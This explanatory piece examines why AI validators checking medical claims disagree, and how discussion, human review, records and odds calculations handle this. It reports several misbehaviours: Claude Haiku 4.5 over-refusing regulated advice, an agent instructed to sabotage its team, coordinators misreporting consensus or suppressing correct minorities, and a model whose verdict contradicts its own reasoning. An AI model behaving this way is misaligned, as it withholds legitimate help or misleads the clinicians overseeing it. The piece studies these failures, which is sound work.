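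Validators can also differ in the kind of evidence they use. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had doctors and fact-checkers check 834 passages from chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Cecil and Freedman mostly chose passages that had divided earlier reviewers or on which GPT-5 had disagreed with a reviewer. The doctors judged from what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to look for a published source.

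The doctors and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the passages, but they would have agreed on about 67% by chance because both groups found errors in most passages. Only the doctors found an error in 17.9% of the passages, and only the fact-checkers did in 9.1%. Two doctors who checked the same passage disagreed with each other 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 33% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the groups may therefore have nothing to do with medical expertise.

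One passage described long-term fatigue and dizziness as a known complication of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks. A fact-checker called this a fabrication after finding no mention of it on the websites of major clinics, but its absence from a few web pages doesn't show that it was made up. A doctor accepted it as a possible complication for some people.

When validators have different evidence, the simplest response is to give each one the other's sources and run both again. If they then agree, nobody has to decide which validator is better. An "unverifiable" verdict from the fact-checker would also help, since its search did not support a stronger verdict.

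### Out-of-date sources

Sometimes two validators disagree because one uses a guideline that a newer version has replaced. The specialist can be the one that is out of date, even if it has its own library of guidelines. For example, if a hospital set up the library in 2023 and never updated it, a general model trained in 2026 may have learned more recent guidance.

This problem can go unnoticed for a long time. None of the 49 studies Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's verdicts changed over time.

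Someone should compare the documents' dates and check that the newer one replaces the older one, since it may just cover different patients. They should then remove the old version and recheck the claims that the validator judged with it.

### Different readings of the claim

Validators can give different verdicts because they apply different criteria. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 73% of the advice-related questions as safe but most of the answers as unsafe. Its stated reason was that an AI should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other models mostly rated the same answers as safe. Debating the details of an answer would not resolve this disagreement, because Haiku's reason applies to any such advice from an AI, whatever the details.

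Validators can also disagree because they choose from different sets of verdicts. LlamaGuard, a specialist safety classifier, could label a question only as safe or unsafe, and labelled 64.2% of the same questions safe. Gemma, a general model, could also choose "dual use", for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. It labelled only 12.7% safe and 58.8% dual use. The two may therefore disagree much less than these figures suggest.

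People who rate the same text may also be measuring different things. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one LLM judge's scores for summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the ratings of crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks). The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarized. Using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap between the two correlations.

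Validators can also flag the same passage but disagree about a claim in it. One passage in the study by Cecil and Freedman stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. It also presented Glucerna, a product for people with diabetes, as made for cystic fibrosis. The doctor and the fact-checker both flagged the passage. But the fact-checker rejected the calorie figure, citing a hospital's advice that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more, while the doctor thought many children do need two or three times the usual amount. If the calorie figure had been a separate claim, they would probably have given different verdicts on it.

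The response is to split the claim, state what "safe" or "wrong" means, and give both validators the same choice of verdicts.

### Different thresholds

Two validators can assign a claim the same probability of being wrong and still disagree about whether to flag it. If both estimate 5%, a validator that flags anything above 1% will flag the claim, and one that flags anything above 10% will accept it.

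Different thresholds for harm have the same effect. Cecil and Freedman's doctors judged, before they saw other reviewers' comments, that 35% of the passages contained an error that would hinder the patient and 30% contained one too minor to matter. Flagging the minor errors as well would nearly double the number of flags, even if the doctors' judgments stayed the same.

Severity ratings in drug databases differ just as much. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared the ratings of 107 interactions in three databases. Micromedex classed 60.7% as major, Drugs.com 22.4% and Lexicomp 15.9%. A validator that flags only major interactions would raise almost four times as many flags with Micromedex as with Lexicomp.

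Even judges that agree about an answer's qualities can weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 LLM judges that chose the better of two answers. Pairs of judges chose different winners in 21.8% of cases where they disagreed about some measured quality of the answers, such as which one was clearer, and in 14.5% of cases where the researchers found no such disagreement.

But a validator that flags more claims doesn't necessarily have a lower threshold. Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses* describes a study of radiologists in which those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. A lower threshold alone would have led them to miss fewer cases. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

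Developers can test for this on claims whose answers they know. If one validator flags more claims and misses fewer errors, the disagreement may disappear once both use a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake is. If it flags more claims but misses more errors, it is the weaker validator, and a new threshold won't fix that. Some validators are poor at checking, like the medical model in *CLExEval* that approved every failed answer.

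### A specialist outside its field

Specialists can mistake a case for one in their own field. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003, *Medical errors as a result of specialization*) gave four patient cases to each of 32 doctors from four branches of internal medicine. The doctors suggested more diagnoses from their own specialty than from outside it, and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities. The study is small and about people, but a validator trained on one field could acquire the same bias from its data.

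Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with heart disease and 20% of patients without it. At a heart clinic where half the patients have heart disease, a patient with the symptom has an 80% chance of having the disease. At a general practice where only 5% of patients have it, the chance is about 17%. A validator trained on the clinic's records could be accurate at the clinic but flag far too many of the practice's claims that a patient does not have heart disease.

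If the claim is outside the specialist's field, its verdict should carry little weight and the router should send the claim elsewhere. Developers who test a specialist with claims from other domains can also count how often it mistakes them for claims in its own field.

### An interaction that the specialist ignores

A specialist can also be right about its own part of a case and miss how that part affects the rest. *Cognition errors in the treatment course of patients with anastomotic failure* describes a patient with a dangerous bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. Doctors used a CT scan to size the stent for the repair. The same scan showed a tumour in the colon, which the team missed because they were focused on the artery. After the repair, part of the colon lost its blood supply, and surgeons found the cancer when they had to remove that part. The bowel then failed to heal properly.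 Operating on the tumour first, while the blood supply was intact, might have prevented this.

*The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, a commentary on such problems, suggests that specialists could improve their general skills, but acknowledges that they may not have time. It also recommends consulting colleagues from other disciplines, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website.

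A validator can fail in the same way if it receives only part of the record. An antibiotic checker may accept a dose of clarithromycin for a chest infection, while a generalist that reads the whole record flags the prescription because the patient also takes simvastatin for cholesterol. Clarithromycin can raise simvastatin to levels that damage muscle. Both verdicts are correct, since the dose is right but the prescription is unsafe for this patient.

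The generalist's objection should be treated as a new claim and checked, because general models can also invent interactions. Databases overlap so little that an interaction's absence from one doesn't refute it.

### Questions on which experts divide

Two validators with the same guideline may still disagree about whether to treat the boy's ear infection now or wait a couple of days, because doctors disagree about this too. Li and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people less as tasks became less structured. Agreement was 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning, although the studies used different measures.

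In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 versus 0.43), which matches the physician figures given earlier. The models could still be worse judges, because their disagreements with physicians could include more serious mistakes.

Experts sometimes seem to disagree only because information is missing. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases in which at least two of them judged whether an AI's answer met a given criterion. In a subset of 8,526 cases, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous as when it involved no uncertainty. The odds were practically the same as with no uncertainty when only the medicine itself was uncertain, possibly because physicians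 can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts was specific to the case, and physicians split most often on answers of borderline quality. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, accounted for just 2.4% of that variation. Missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

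Group review doesn't always produce agreement. Schaekermann studied 4,543 cases in which experts classifying stages of sleep tried to resolve their differences, and some disagreements persisted.

When experts still disagree after seeing the same complete information, the system should report both positions and let the clinician and patient choose. A single confident verdict would hide from them that they have a choice.

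### How to find the cause

Telling one validator that the other disagrees and asking it to reconsider may make it less accurate. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested something similar by telling models that an expert disagreed with their answers. On medical questions, the accuracy of five models fell from 87.3% to 79.3%. On a smaller set of questions, the accuracy of four others, including Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 90.4% to 87.3%.

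It is safer to change one condition at a time and see when the disagreement disappears. This requires a record of the evidence behind each verdict. The medical experts in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) kept one by grouping research abstracts by quality, date and relevance, then citing them in their explanations. With such a record, a hospital could go through these steps:

1. Run each validator several times on the same text to see whether its verdict is stable.
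2. Compare the sources and their dates, then give both validators the same current evidence.
3. Write the claim out in full, define "safe" or "wrong", and offer both validators the same verdicts.
4. Ask for a probability of error and a severity, and compare the thresholds.
5. Check whether the claim is in the specialist's field, and whether the generalist's objection depends on a fact that the specialist never received.
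6. If the disagreement remains, ask at least two human experts to judge the claim separately. If they disagree too, report both views.

Suppose the specialist flags the boy's 700 mg twice a day in every run and the generalist accepts it in every run, so random variation is unlikely to be the cause. The specialist's source is an old reference that gives 40–45 mg per kilogram a day, or at most 765 mg a day for this boy. The specialist accepts the dose when given the current guideline, so the hospital should replace the reference. A vote or a stronger model might have settled this claim, but the specialist would have kept flagging correct doses for other children.

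## What goes wrong when a disagreement is settled by discussion or by a person?

Finding the cause of a disagreement takes time, and many systems skip it. They let the agents discuss the claim until they agree, or they pass it to a person. But agents in a discussion often settle on a verdict for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, and people who see too many flags stop reading them.

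### Six ways to run a discussion

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how discussions between medical agents fail. The current version, from May 2026, covers six published designs.

| Design | Who takes part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ColaCare | Doctors with assigned roles, who review a coordinator's summary | A final agent |
| MedAgents | Specialists recruited for each case, who review a coordinator's summary | A final agent |
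| MAC | General medical experts in open debate | A supervisor, once it finds a consensus |
| HealthcareAgent | One general doctor, plus reviewers for ethics, emergencies and medical errors | A final agent |
| MDAgents | One agent for easy cases, specialists or whole teams for harder ones | A final agent |
| ReConcile | General medical agents that read each other's answers | A vote weighted by confidence |

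Each design answered 100 questions from each of six medical test sets, three with text and three with images. The researchers repeated this with four models for each kind of question, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so a "radiologist" and a "cardiologist" differed only in their instructions. As in a panel of validators, the agents judged each other's answers and their disagreements had to be settled, although they were answering exam questions rather than checking claims.

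The discussions hardly changed accuracy. According to the published counts, a single model answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, and the six team designs answered between 70.2% and 74.3% correctly. Some teams did worse than the model they were built on. GPT-5.2 alone answered 77 of 100 questions about research abstracts correctly, while the six teams that used it answered between 67 and 72 correctly.

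To find out why, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the discussions at fixed points and look for ten types of failure:

- **Reading the case:** inventing facts, or ignoring the image or the question.
- **Discussing it:** recruiting the wrong specialists, giving generic answers in a specialist role, repeating earlier views, or leaving a conflict unresolved.
- **Deciding:** suppressing a correct minority view, trusting a source because of its title or style (authority bias), overlooking contradictions, or reversing a verdict without new evidence.

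To test this auditor, they took 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not for each type of failure, and three clinical experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict. The last column below is a rough correction that assumes the experts would have confirmed the same share of all the flags as in the sample.

| Failure | Cases flagged | Flags the experts confirmed (of 20) | Cases after correction |
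|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge not used | 42.73% | 12 | about 26% |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 | about 19% |
| Correct minority view suppressed | 5.11% | 14 | about 4% |

The experts found no missed failures among the unflagged steps for these three types, but 20 steps is a small sample. They also disagreed with each other fairly often about authority bias and suppression. The auditor was one of the models under test, and on image questions it found the least suppression in teams built on Gemini 3 Flash (2.76% of cases, against 4.43% to 9.95% for the others). The auditor may have been biased towards those teams, or they may have been better.

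In the most common failure, found in 98.4% of the cases checked for it, at least one agent restated an earlier view without adding anything. This does no harm when all the agents are already right, but it means that agents who agree after a discussion often do so only because they agreed before it.

### Two votes against the radiologist

In the MedAgents design, three agents were consulted on whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The radiology agent said they were enlarged and noted possible pressure from a mass. The cardiology and internal medicine agents both described them as normal.

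The coordinator noticed the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported it. The ventricles were enlarged, so the radiology agent had been right. All three human experts classed the case as suppression of a correct minority.

The coordinator counted the answers, when it could have gone back to the scan or asked the other two agents what they could see that ruled out enlargement. Two matching answers from copies of one model are not much stronger evidence than one. The agreement among the ten agents that confirmed a false flaw in OpenSSL was weak evidence for the same reason.

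Suppression was rare overall partly because most cases had no correct minority to suppress. A case where all the agents start out wrong, for example, still counts in the total. The 5.11% figure also leaves out ReConcile, which decides by vote and gives no explanation that the auditor could check. The study doesn't report how often teams overruled a correct minority when they had one, which would be a more useful figure.

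### Deferring to a title

Another case shows that it would be risky for the coordinator always to trust the specialist. A baby was healthy at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby food. Agents in the roles of paediatrician, geneticist and neonatologist all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process one of the sugars in milk. They argued that the baby food had introduced lactose, the main sugar in milk.

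The coordinator accepted this, noting that all three specialists agreed and that neonatology gave further support. The correct diagnosis was hereditary fructose intolerance, an inability to process the sugar in fruit properly, which fits a baby who tolerated feeding from birth and became ill only after weaning. A vote would also have failed, since all three agents were wrong. The coordinator needed to check their explanation against the dates in the case.

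A coordinator can go wrong by following the majority or a job title. A rule that corrects one error can make the other worse. In both cases the coordinator used a substitute for evidence that was available.

Titles are an especially poor guide in these systems because the agents often show no specialist knowledge to match them. In one case, an internal medicine agent had to decide whether a tumour was bloody. It wrongly said yes because the specimen looked "reddish" and "moist", a reason that required no medical knowledge. Reviewing is the part of the process most like a validator's job, and agents seem to use less specialist knowledge there than in their initial analyses. In the first round, the auditor flagged about 13% of initial analyses as generic, compared with 24% of reviews. But some of those reviews may just have been short, and only 12 of the 20 flags that the experts checked were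 right.

Authority bias became more common in later rounds. The auditor found it in 35% of the coordinators' first-round summaries, 63% of second-round summaries and 69% of third-round summaries. Longer discussion may not be the cause, because teams that agreed quickly never reached a second round, which left harder or more disputed cases for the later rounds. The later samples were also much smaller, with 4,802 summaries from the first round, 310 from the second and 96 from the third. Still, a hospital that adds rounds to resolve disagreement should not expect them to help much.

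The auditor also flagged this bias far more often in first-round summaries for image questions (59%) than for text questions (12%). A likely reason is that a coordinator can easily reread the case notes but tends to rely on the specialists' descriptions of a scan.

### The older figure for suppression

Papers that cite the first version of *MedAgentAudit* give much higher rates of suppression. For example, *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) repeats that multi-agent systems suppressed correct minority opinions in 24–38% of cases. The range comes from averages for the six designs in the 2025 version.

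That version's method probably inflated the number. It sorted cases into four patterns of majority and minority opinion, and for nearly every design and test set the four patterns account for about 100% of cases, leaving no room for those in which the agents agreed from the start. The rate of suppression also closely followed the rate of wrong answers. On the hardest exam, ColaCare got 83% of the questions wrong, and the study reported suppression in 81.5% of cases. On the easiest, the figures were about 13% and 11%. The measure seems to have counted almost every wrong answer as a suppressed minority, even though some teams must have been unanimously wrong. When people coded the failures by hand for the same version, suppression made up only 5.9% of them.

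The newer figure is better, though still rough. Based on it, suppression seems to be an occasional problem, while shared mistakes and empty discussion seem to be bigger problems.

### Splitting the difference

Agents that really differ in knowledge also handle disagreement badly. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. In one exercise, the team had to rank 15 items by usefulness after a yacht fire, and the researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind the official ranking. In others, teams of different models answered hard exam questions.

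The researchers measured how far each team fell short of its best member working alone:

shortfall = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If the best member gets 80 questions right and the team gets 60, the shortfall is 25%. On the exam questions, the shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. Telling the team which member was the expert helped only a little, even with instructions tuned to encourage deference, so the main difficulty was using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert. Pappu and colleagues cite older research in which groups of people usually reached the expert's level once they knew who the expert was.

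In the transcripts, the agents seemed to look for a middle position between the expert's and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. The design of the final vote also contributed to the problem, since an expert who convinces nobody has one vote in four.

Compromise is particularly bad for claims that have a definite answer. Suppose one validator approves 700 mg of amoxicillin twice a day for the boy who weighs 17 kg, and another, using the outdated reference, approves only 350 mg. They might agree on 525 mg, which is about 62 mg per kilogram a day. That is too low for the current guideline and too high for the old one, but the validators would report it as a consensus.

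Compromise does have the advantage of limiting sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team, the team's performance hardly suffered. A team that deferred more to whichever agent sounded most expert would probably be easier to sabotage. This is a reason to defer only to agents that give evidence others can check, because a saboteur would find such evidence harder to supply than confidence.

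I think these results are consistent with the finding of authority bias. The agents in one study gave a real expert too little weight, and the coordinators in the other gave job titles too much. In both studies, the weight an opinion received had little to do with how well its holder could support it.

### A bias towards approval

Some systems lean towards one answer whatever the arguments. Seck tested this on appeals against American health insurers. These insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and a doctor who disagrees with a refusal can appeal. The system can overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it, or send the case back because of a procedural fault.

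Seck compared a new system, Cognitive Core, with two standard ways of instructing a language model, on 11 cases. The paper prints scores of 10, 6 and 5 out of 11, but the ticks in its own table add up to fewer. The table gives these results:

| | Right answers (of 11) | Refusals wrongly overturned in full (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 9 | 1 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions | 5 | 5 |
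| Plan-and-Solve, which plans before it answers | 4 | 6 |

All three systems correctly overturned the three refusals that should have been overturned, so their errors were mostly in favor of overturning. The instructions had presented all four outcomes as equally valid. In one case, Plan-and-Solve wrote about 19,000 characters of analysis, correctly concluded that the patient did not meet the criteria, and then overturned the refusal anyway. A simple check that the verdict follows from the stated reasons might fix this, but asking for more reasoning would not.

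There are only eleven cases, and Seck chose them to expose this kind of failure, so they can show that the bias exists but not how common it is. A validator with the same bias would have high specificity and poor sensitivity.

To prevent such errors, Cognitive Core has one step challenge each decision and another judge whether the challenge has merit. This didn't always work. One patient wanted surgery at two levels of the neck but met the criteria for only one. The system first decided, correctly, to overturn part of the refusal. After a challenge, it switched to overturning the whole refusal. That decision failed a second challenge, and the system passed the case to a person.

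Seck emphasises that both of Cognitive Core's errors went to a person before anyone acted on them, whereas the other systems' errors would have gone through unnoticed. That is an advantage, but according to the table, the system stopped seven of the 11 cases for a person to review. Picking seven cases at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time.

### Giving the disagreement to a doctor

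Passing a dispute to a person is the usual last resort, and it assumes the person can tell which side is right. Few experiments seem to have tested this by giving doctors opposite verdicts from two AI systems. The closest experiment used a single system that presented its advice in different ways.

For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 American intensive-care doctors. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI had done well on past patients overall but worse on complicated ones, and the researchers deliberately chose complicated cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

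Each doctor saw one kind of advice, and had no advice in one randomly chosen case.

| Advice | Doctors chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. This is surprising because the recommendation was usually wrong. Doctors seem to have used it as a starting point. When it was poor, they tended to choose a similar treatment, such as one with slightly more or less fluid, and those choices were much more likely to be good than less similar treatments.

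Doctors who saw several options gave an answer that was on the list more often than doctors without advice did, whether or not the list was any good. Several were uncomfortable when the options conflicted, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Two validators that disagree would put a doctor in much the same position.

The list of options to avoid is the closest thing in the experiment to a validator's flag. When the list wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose a listed treatment 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. A false alarm can therefore do harm even when a doctor makes the final decision. Many of these doctors (23) also said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. A flag on the boy's prescription would probably be more useful if it also gave the recommended dose range.

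A doctor may also see no sign that a question is disputed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical decision to 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer every time on a typical case, and how much a model's answers varied had no clear relation to how much physicians disagreed. So even if a validator gives the same verdict in ten runs, a doctor reading that verdict can't tell whether other doctors would be divided.

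### Why doctors dismiss correct flags

When flags become routine, people can end up overriding most of them, as doctors did with drug-interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 of these alerts there during 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, about 92%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes high override rates to irrelevant alerts, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases.

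A doctor who overrides a warning may still accept it. In Medina, the most common reason for an override was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). If these are shares of all overrides, doctors gave other reasons for only about 40%. The recorded reason doesn't show whether the doctor then did the monitoring, because choosing a reason from a list can be the quickest way to close an alert.

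Doctors also override some alerts far more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency departments to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% for the rest. A doctor who knows a patient has tolerated a drug has some reason to override the alert, although past tolerance doesn't guarantee future safety.

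*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of one system's alerts were correct in content, but that many were not relevant to the patient. An accurate but irrelevant alert would count as correct if the claim were "these drugs can interact", but as a false alarm if it were "this patient should not take them together", which is the only claim a doctor cares about.

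*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so doctors miss the ones that could have prevented harm. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, a doctor who closes them all unread is right 95 times and saves time on every one. The five mistakes may cause no harm, or cause it days later on another ward, so the doctor rarely gets a reason to stop.

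Adding a validator can therefore reduce the number of errors a hospital prevents. In an invented example, one validator flags 90 of 100 wrong claims and doctors act on half of those flags, which prevents 45 errors. A second validator raises the number flagged to 96, but its false alarms make doctors more dismissive, so they act on only 30% of correct flags and prevent about 29 errors. Any hospital that flags a claim whenever either validator does is taking this risk.

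Doctors also disregard good advice that doesn't arrive as an alert, like the NOHARM doctors who left out recommendations from their chatbot.

### Liability for an ignored flag

A doctor who overrides a flag has to consider what will happen if it was correct. Suppose a validator raises 1,000 flags in a month, 950 of them false, and a doctor overrides one of the 50 correct ones and the patient is seriously harmed. A jury would see only that flag, knowing how the case ended, and might well conclude that the doctor had ignored a clear warning, even though it looked much less clear among 950 false ones.

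Fear of this could lead doctors to obey flags they believe are wrong. That would protect doctors more than patients, since withholding a drug because of a false alarm can also cause harm. The same fear could make hospitals reluctant to install a sensitive validator, because every flag creates evidence that somebody might use against them. How strongly jurors would react is an empirical question, but the fear can influence doctors even if they don't know the answer.

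If a specialist validator accepted a prescription and a generalist flagged it, a doctor who followed the specialist had some support. Judging the doctor fairly requires a record of both verdicts, because the flag alone would omit that support and the final approval alone would omit the warning. It also requires the generalist's false alarm rate at the time and the doctor's reason for overriding the flag.

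### What a merged summary hides

A coordinator that merges several opinions can erase a disagreement before any person sees it. In one case from *MedAgentAudit*, three agents had to describe an asymmetry in a patient's skull. Two took a sign to mean that a bone at the base of the skull had rotated right, and the third took the same sign to mean it had rotated left, but all three chose the same answer. On review, one of them wrote that all the analyses consistently supported that answer, and the team gave it, although it was wrong.

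A doctor who saw only "three out of three agree" would have had no reason to look further. The agents' contradictory readings of the sign were the best available evidence that something was wrong, since at least one agent must have misread it. A system that compares only verdicts can't detect this kind of disagreement.

Coordinators overlooked contradictions mostly in the disputed cases. The auditor found this in 3.4% of first-round summaries but in 70% of third-round summaries (67 of 96). Summaries also leave out facts. In the 2025 version of the study, Gu and colleagues had an auditor identify the facts needed for a correct diagnosis and track them through the discussion. Depending on the design, 11% to 63% of these facts were missing from the conclusion.

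### What to record

A useful record of a disagreement includes each validator's verdict, the evidence for it, its scope, and who made the final decision. An example would be a record of a disagreement over the clarithromycin prescription in the previous section, where the patient also takes simvastatin.

| | Antibiotic checker | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Accept | Flag |
| Evidence | Dosing guideline, with its date | The patient's medication list and a database entry on the interaction |
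| Scope | The dose is right for a chest infection | The prescription is unsafe alongside simvastatin |
| Not checked | Other drugs | The dose |

Below this, the record would include a named pharmacist's decision to pause the simvastatin until the course of antibiotics ended, and the reason for it. Any reader could then see that both validators were right. An entry of "one accepted, one flagged" would have looked like a contradiction, and "approved with changes" would have left out the reason for the change.

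Each validator's verdict should be the one it gave before seeing anyone else's. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), models first assessed a case alone and then saw an expert clinician's reasoning. Their answers moved substantially towards the clinician's, even though they were still instructed to do their own analysis. The clinician was right in that test, so the change could be an improvement, but agreement reached in this way is not a second opinion. If a validator later changes its verdict, the record should include both versions and the new evidence that prompted the change.

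A hospital can also test how easily its validators are persuaded, using the method described in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). Models that start with the right answer are given a wrong one, supported by a plausible but invented clinical argument. Models that start with the wrong answer are given the right one, supported by genuine reasoning. A good validator would reject the invented argument and accept the genuine one.

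Evidence should be specific enough to look up, such as a passage in a dated guideline, a region of a scan or the output of a test. "Radiology supports this" is not evidence. The validators' reasons should appear side by side so that a reader can spot contradictions between validators that gave the same verdict.

The scope records which claim the validator judged and what it didn't check. For example, it shows whether the validator checked only that an alert is correct about two drugs, or also that the alert is relevant to the patient.

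The record of a decision should include who or what made it, the reason, and any verdict that was overruled. It should also include whether the system decided by counting votes. In the case of the enlarged ventricles, a doctor who read "two to one, radiology dissenting, scan not re-examined" would have known to look at the scan.

Keeping a record as the system works is better than asking a model to reconstruct it afterwards, because a later explanation can be tidier than what happened. Seck's system saves the output of each step as it runs, in a log that reveals any later changes to it. Gu and colleagues also saved every agent's instructions and replies. These logs are much too long for a doctor to read during a consultation, so the doctor needs a short version, with the full log available if something goes wrong.

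## How should conflicting verdicts be weighed?

A good record shows why two validators disagreed, but someone still has to decide what to do with the claim. The right decision depends on how common unsafe claims are, how often each validator makes each kind of mistake, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Given these figures, simple arithmetic is enough to work out which verdict to follow. Most proposed methods are designed to work without some of them.

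### Turning verdicts into odds

The calculation uses odds instead of percentages. If 5% of claims are unsafe, there is one unsafe claim for every 19 sound ones, so the starting odds are 1/19. Each verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the validator gives that verdict on unsafe claims than on sound ones:

likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

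likelihood ratio of an acceptance = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

odds that the claim is unsafe = starting odds × specialist's ratio × generalist's ratio

This works only if the validators' errors are independent, an assumption that matters a great deal later on. Take two invented validators:

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
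| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 18 | 5.33 |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 0.105 | 0.235 |

Suppose the specialist flags a prescription and the generalist accepts it. The odds that it is unsafe are 1/19 × 18 × 0.235, or 0.223. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 18.2%. If only the generalist flags the prescription, the odds are 1/19 × 0.105 × 5.33, and the probability is 2.9%.

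The generalist's flag is some evidence that the prescription is unsafe. On its own, it would mean a 21.9% chance. But the specialist accepts 95% of sound prescriptions and only 10% of unsafe ones, so its acceptance cuts the odds that the prescription is unsafe by a factor of nearly ten.

The next step is to compare the probability, p, with the cost threshold for flagging. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, flagging is cheaper on average when:

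p > 1 / (1 + k)

For k = 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so when only one validator flags a claim, the hospital should follow the specialist, acting on its flag and ignoring the generalist's. The table shows the expected results per 1,000 claims and the smallest k at which acting makes sense.

| Verdicts | Unsafe claims | Sound claims | Chance of being unsafe | Act if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
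| Both flag | 36 | 7 | 83.5% | 0.2 |
| Only the specialist flags | 9 | 40 | 18.2% | 4.5 |
| Only the generalist flags | 4 | 135 | 2.9% | 34 |
| Neither flags | 1 | 767 | 0.13% | 767 |

If k is above about 34, the hospital should act on either flag. Two hospitals with the same validators can therefore reasonably treat the same disagreement differently if one checks chemotherapy doses and the other checks skin creams.

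These figures hold only for claims in the specialist's field. Outside it, the specialist's sensitivity might fall to 0.60 and its specificity to 0.70. A claim flagged only by the specialist would then have a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, compared with 13.8% for a claim flagged only by the generalist. With k = 20, the hospital should follow the generalist on these claims. A rule that always favours the same validator would therefore be wrong either inside or outside the specialist's field.

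### Acting on either flag, on both, or asking a person

A hospital may prefer to follow a simple policy rather than do a calculation for every claim. The table compares four policies on the same 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsafe, with the specialist working in its own field. Errors are weighted so that one false alarm counts as 1.

| Policy | Unsafe claims caught | False alarms | Cost if k = 20 | Cost if k = 50 |
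|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the specialist | 45 | 48 | 148 | 298 |
| Act on either flag | 49 | 183 | 203 | 233 |
| Act only if both flag | 36 | 7 | 287 | 707 |
| Act if both flag, and have a person review disagreements | 49 | 7 | 27, plus 189 reviews | 57, plus 189 reviews |

Requiring both validators to flag a claim misses 14 unsafe claims, which gives this policy the highest weighted error total at either value of k. It would have the lowest total of the three automatic policies only if a miss counted less than 4.5 times as much as a false alarm.

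The table's strong results for review assume that the reviewer is always right. Only 13 of the 189 disputed claims are unsafe, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop looking closely. If the reviewer recognised nine of the 13, the hospital would catch 45 unsafe claims in total, the same number as if it followed the specialist. Review would still remove most of the false alarms.

### When both validators make the same mistake

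If the errors are independent, the two validators both miss only one of the 50 unsafe claims. But models learn from much of the same text and can share blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of unsafe claims that each validator misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

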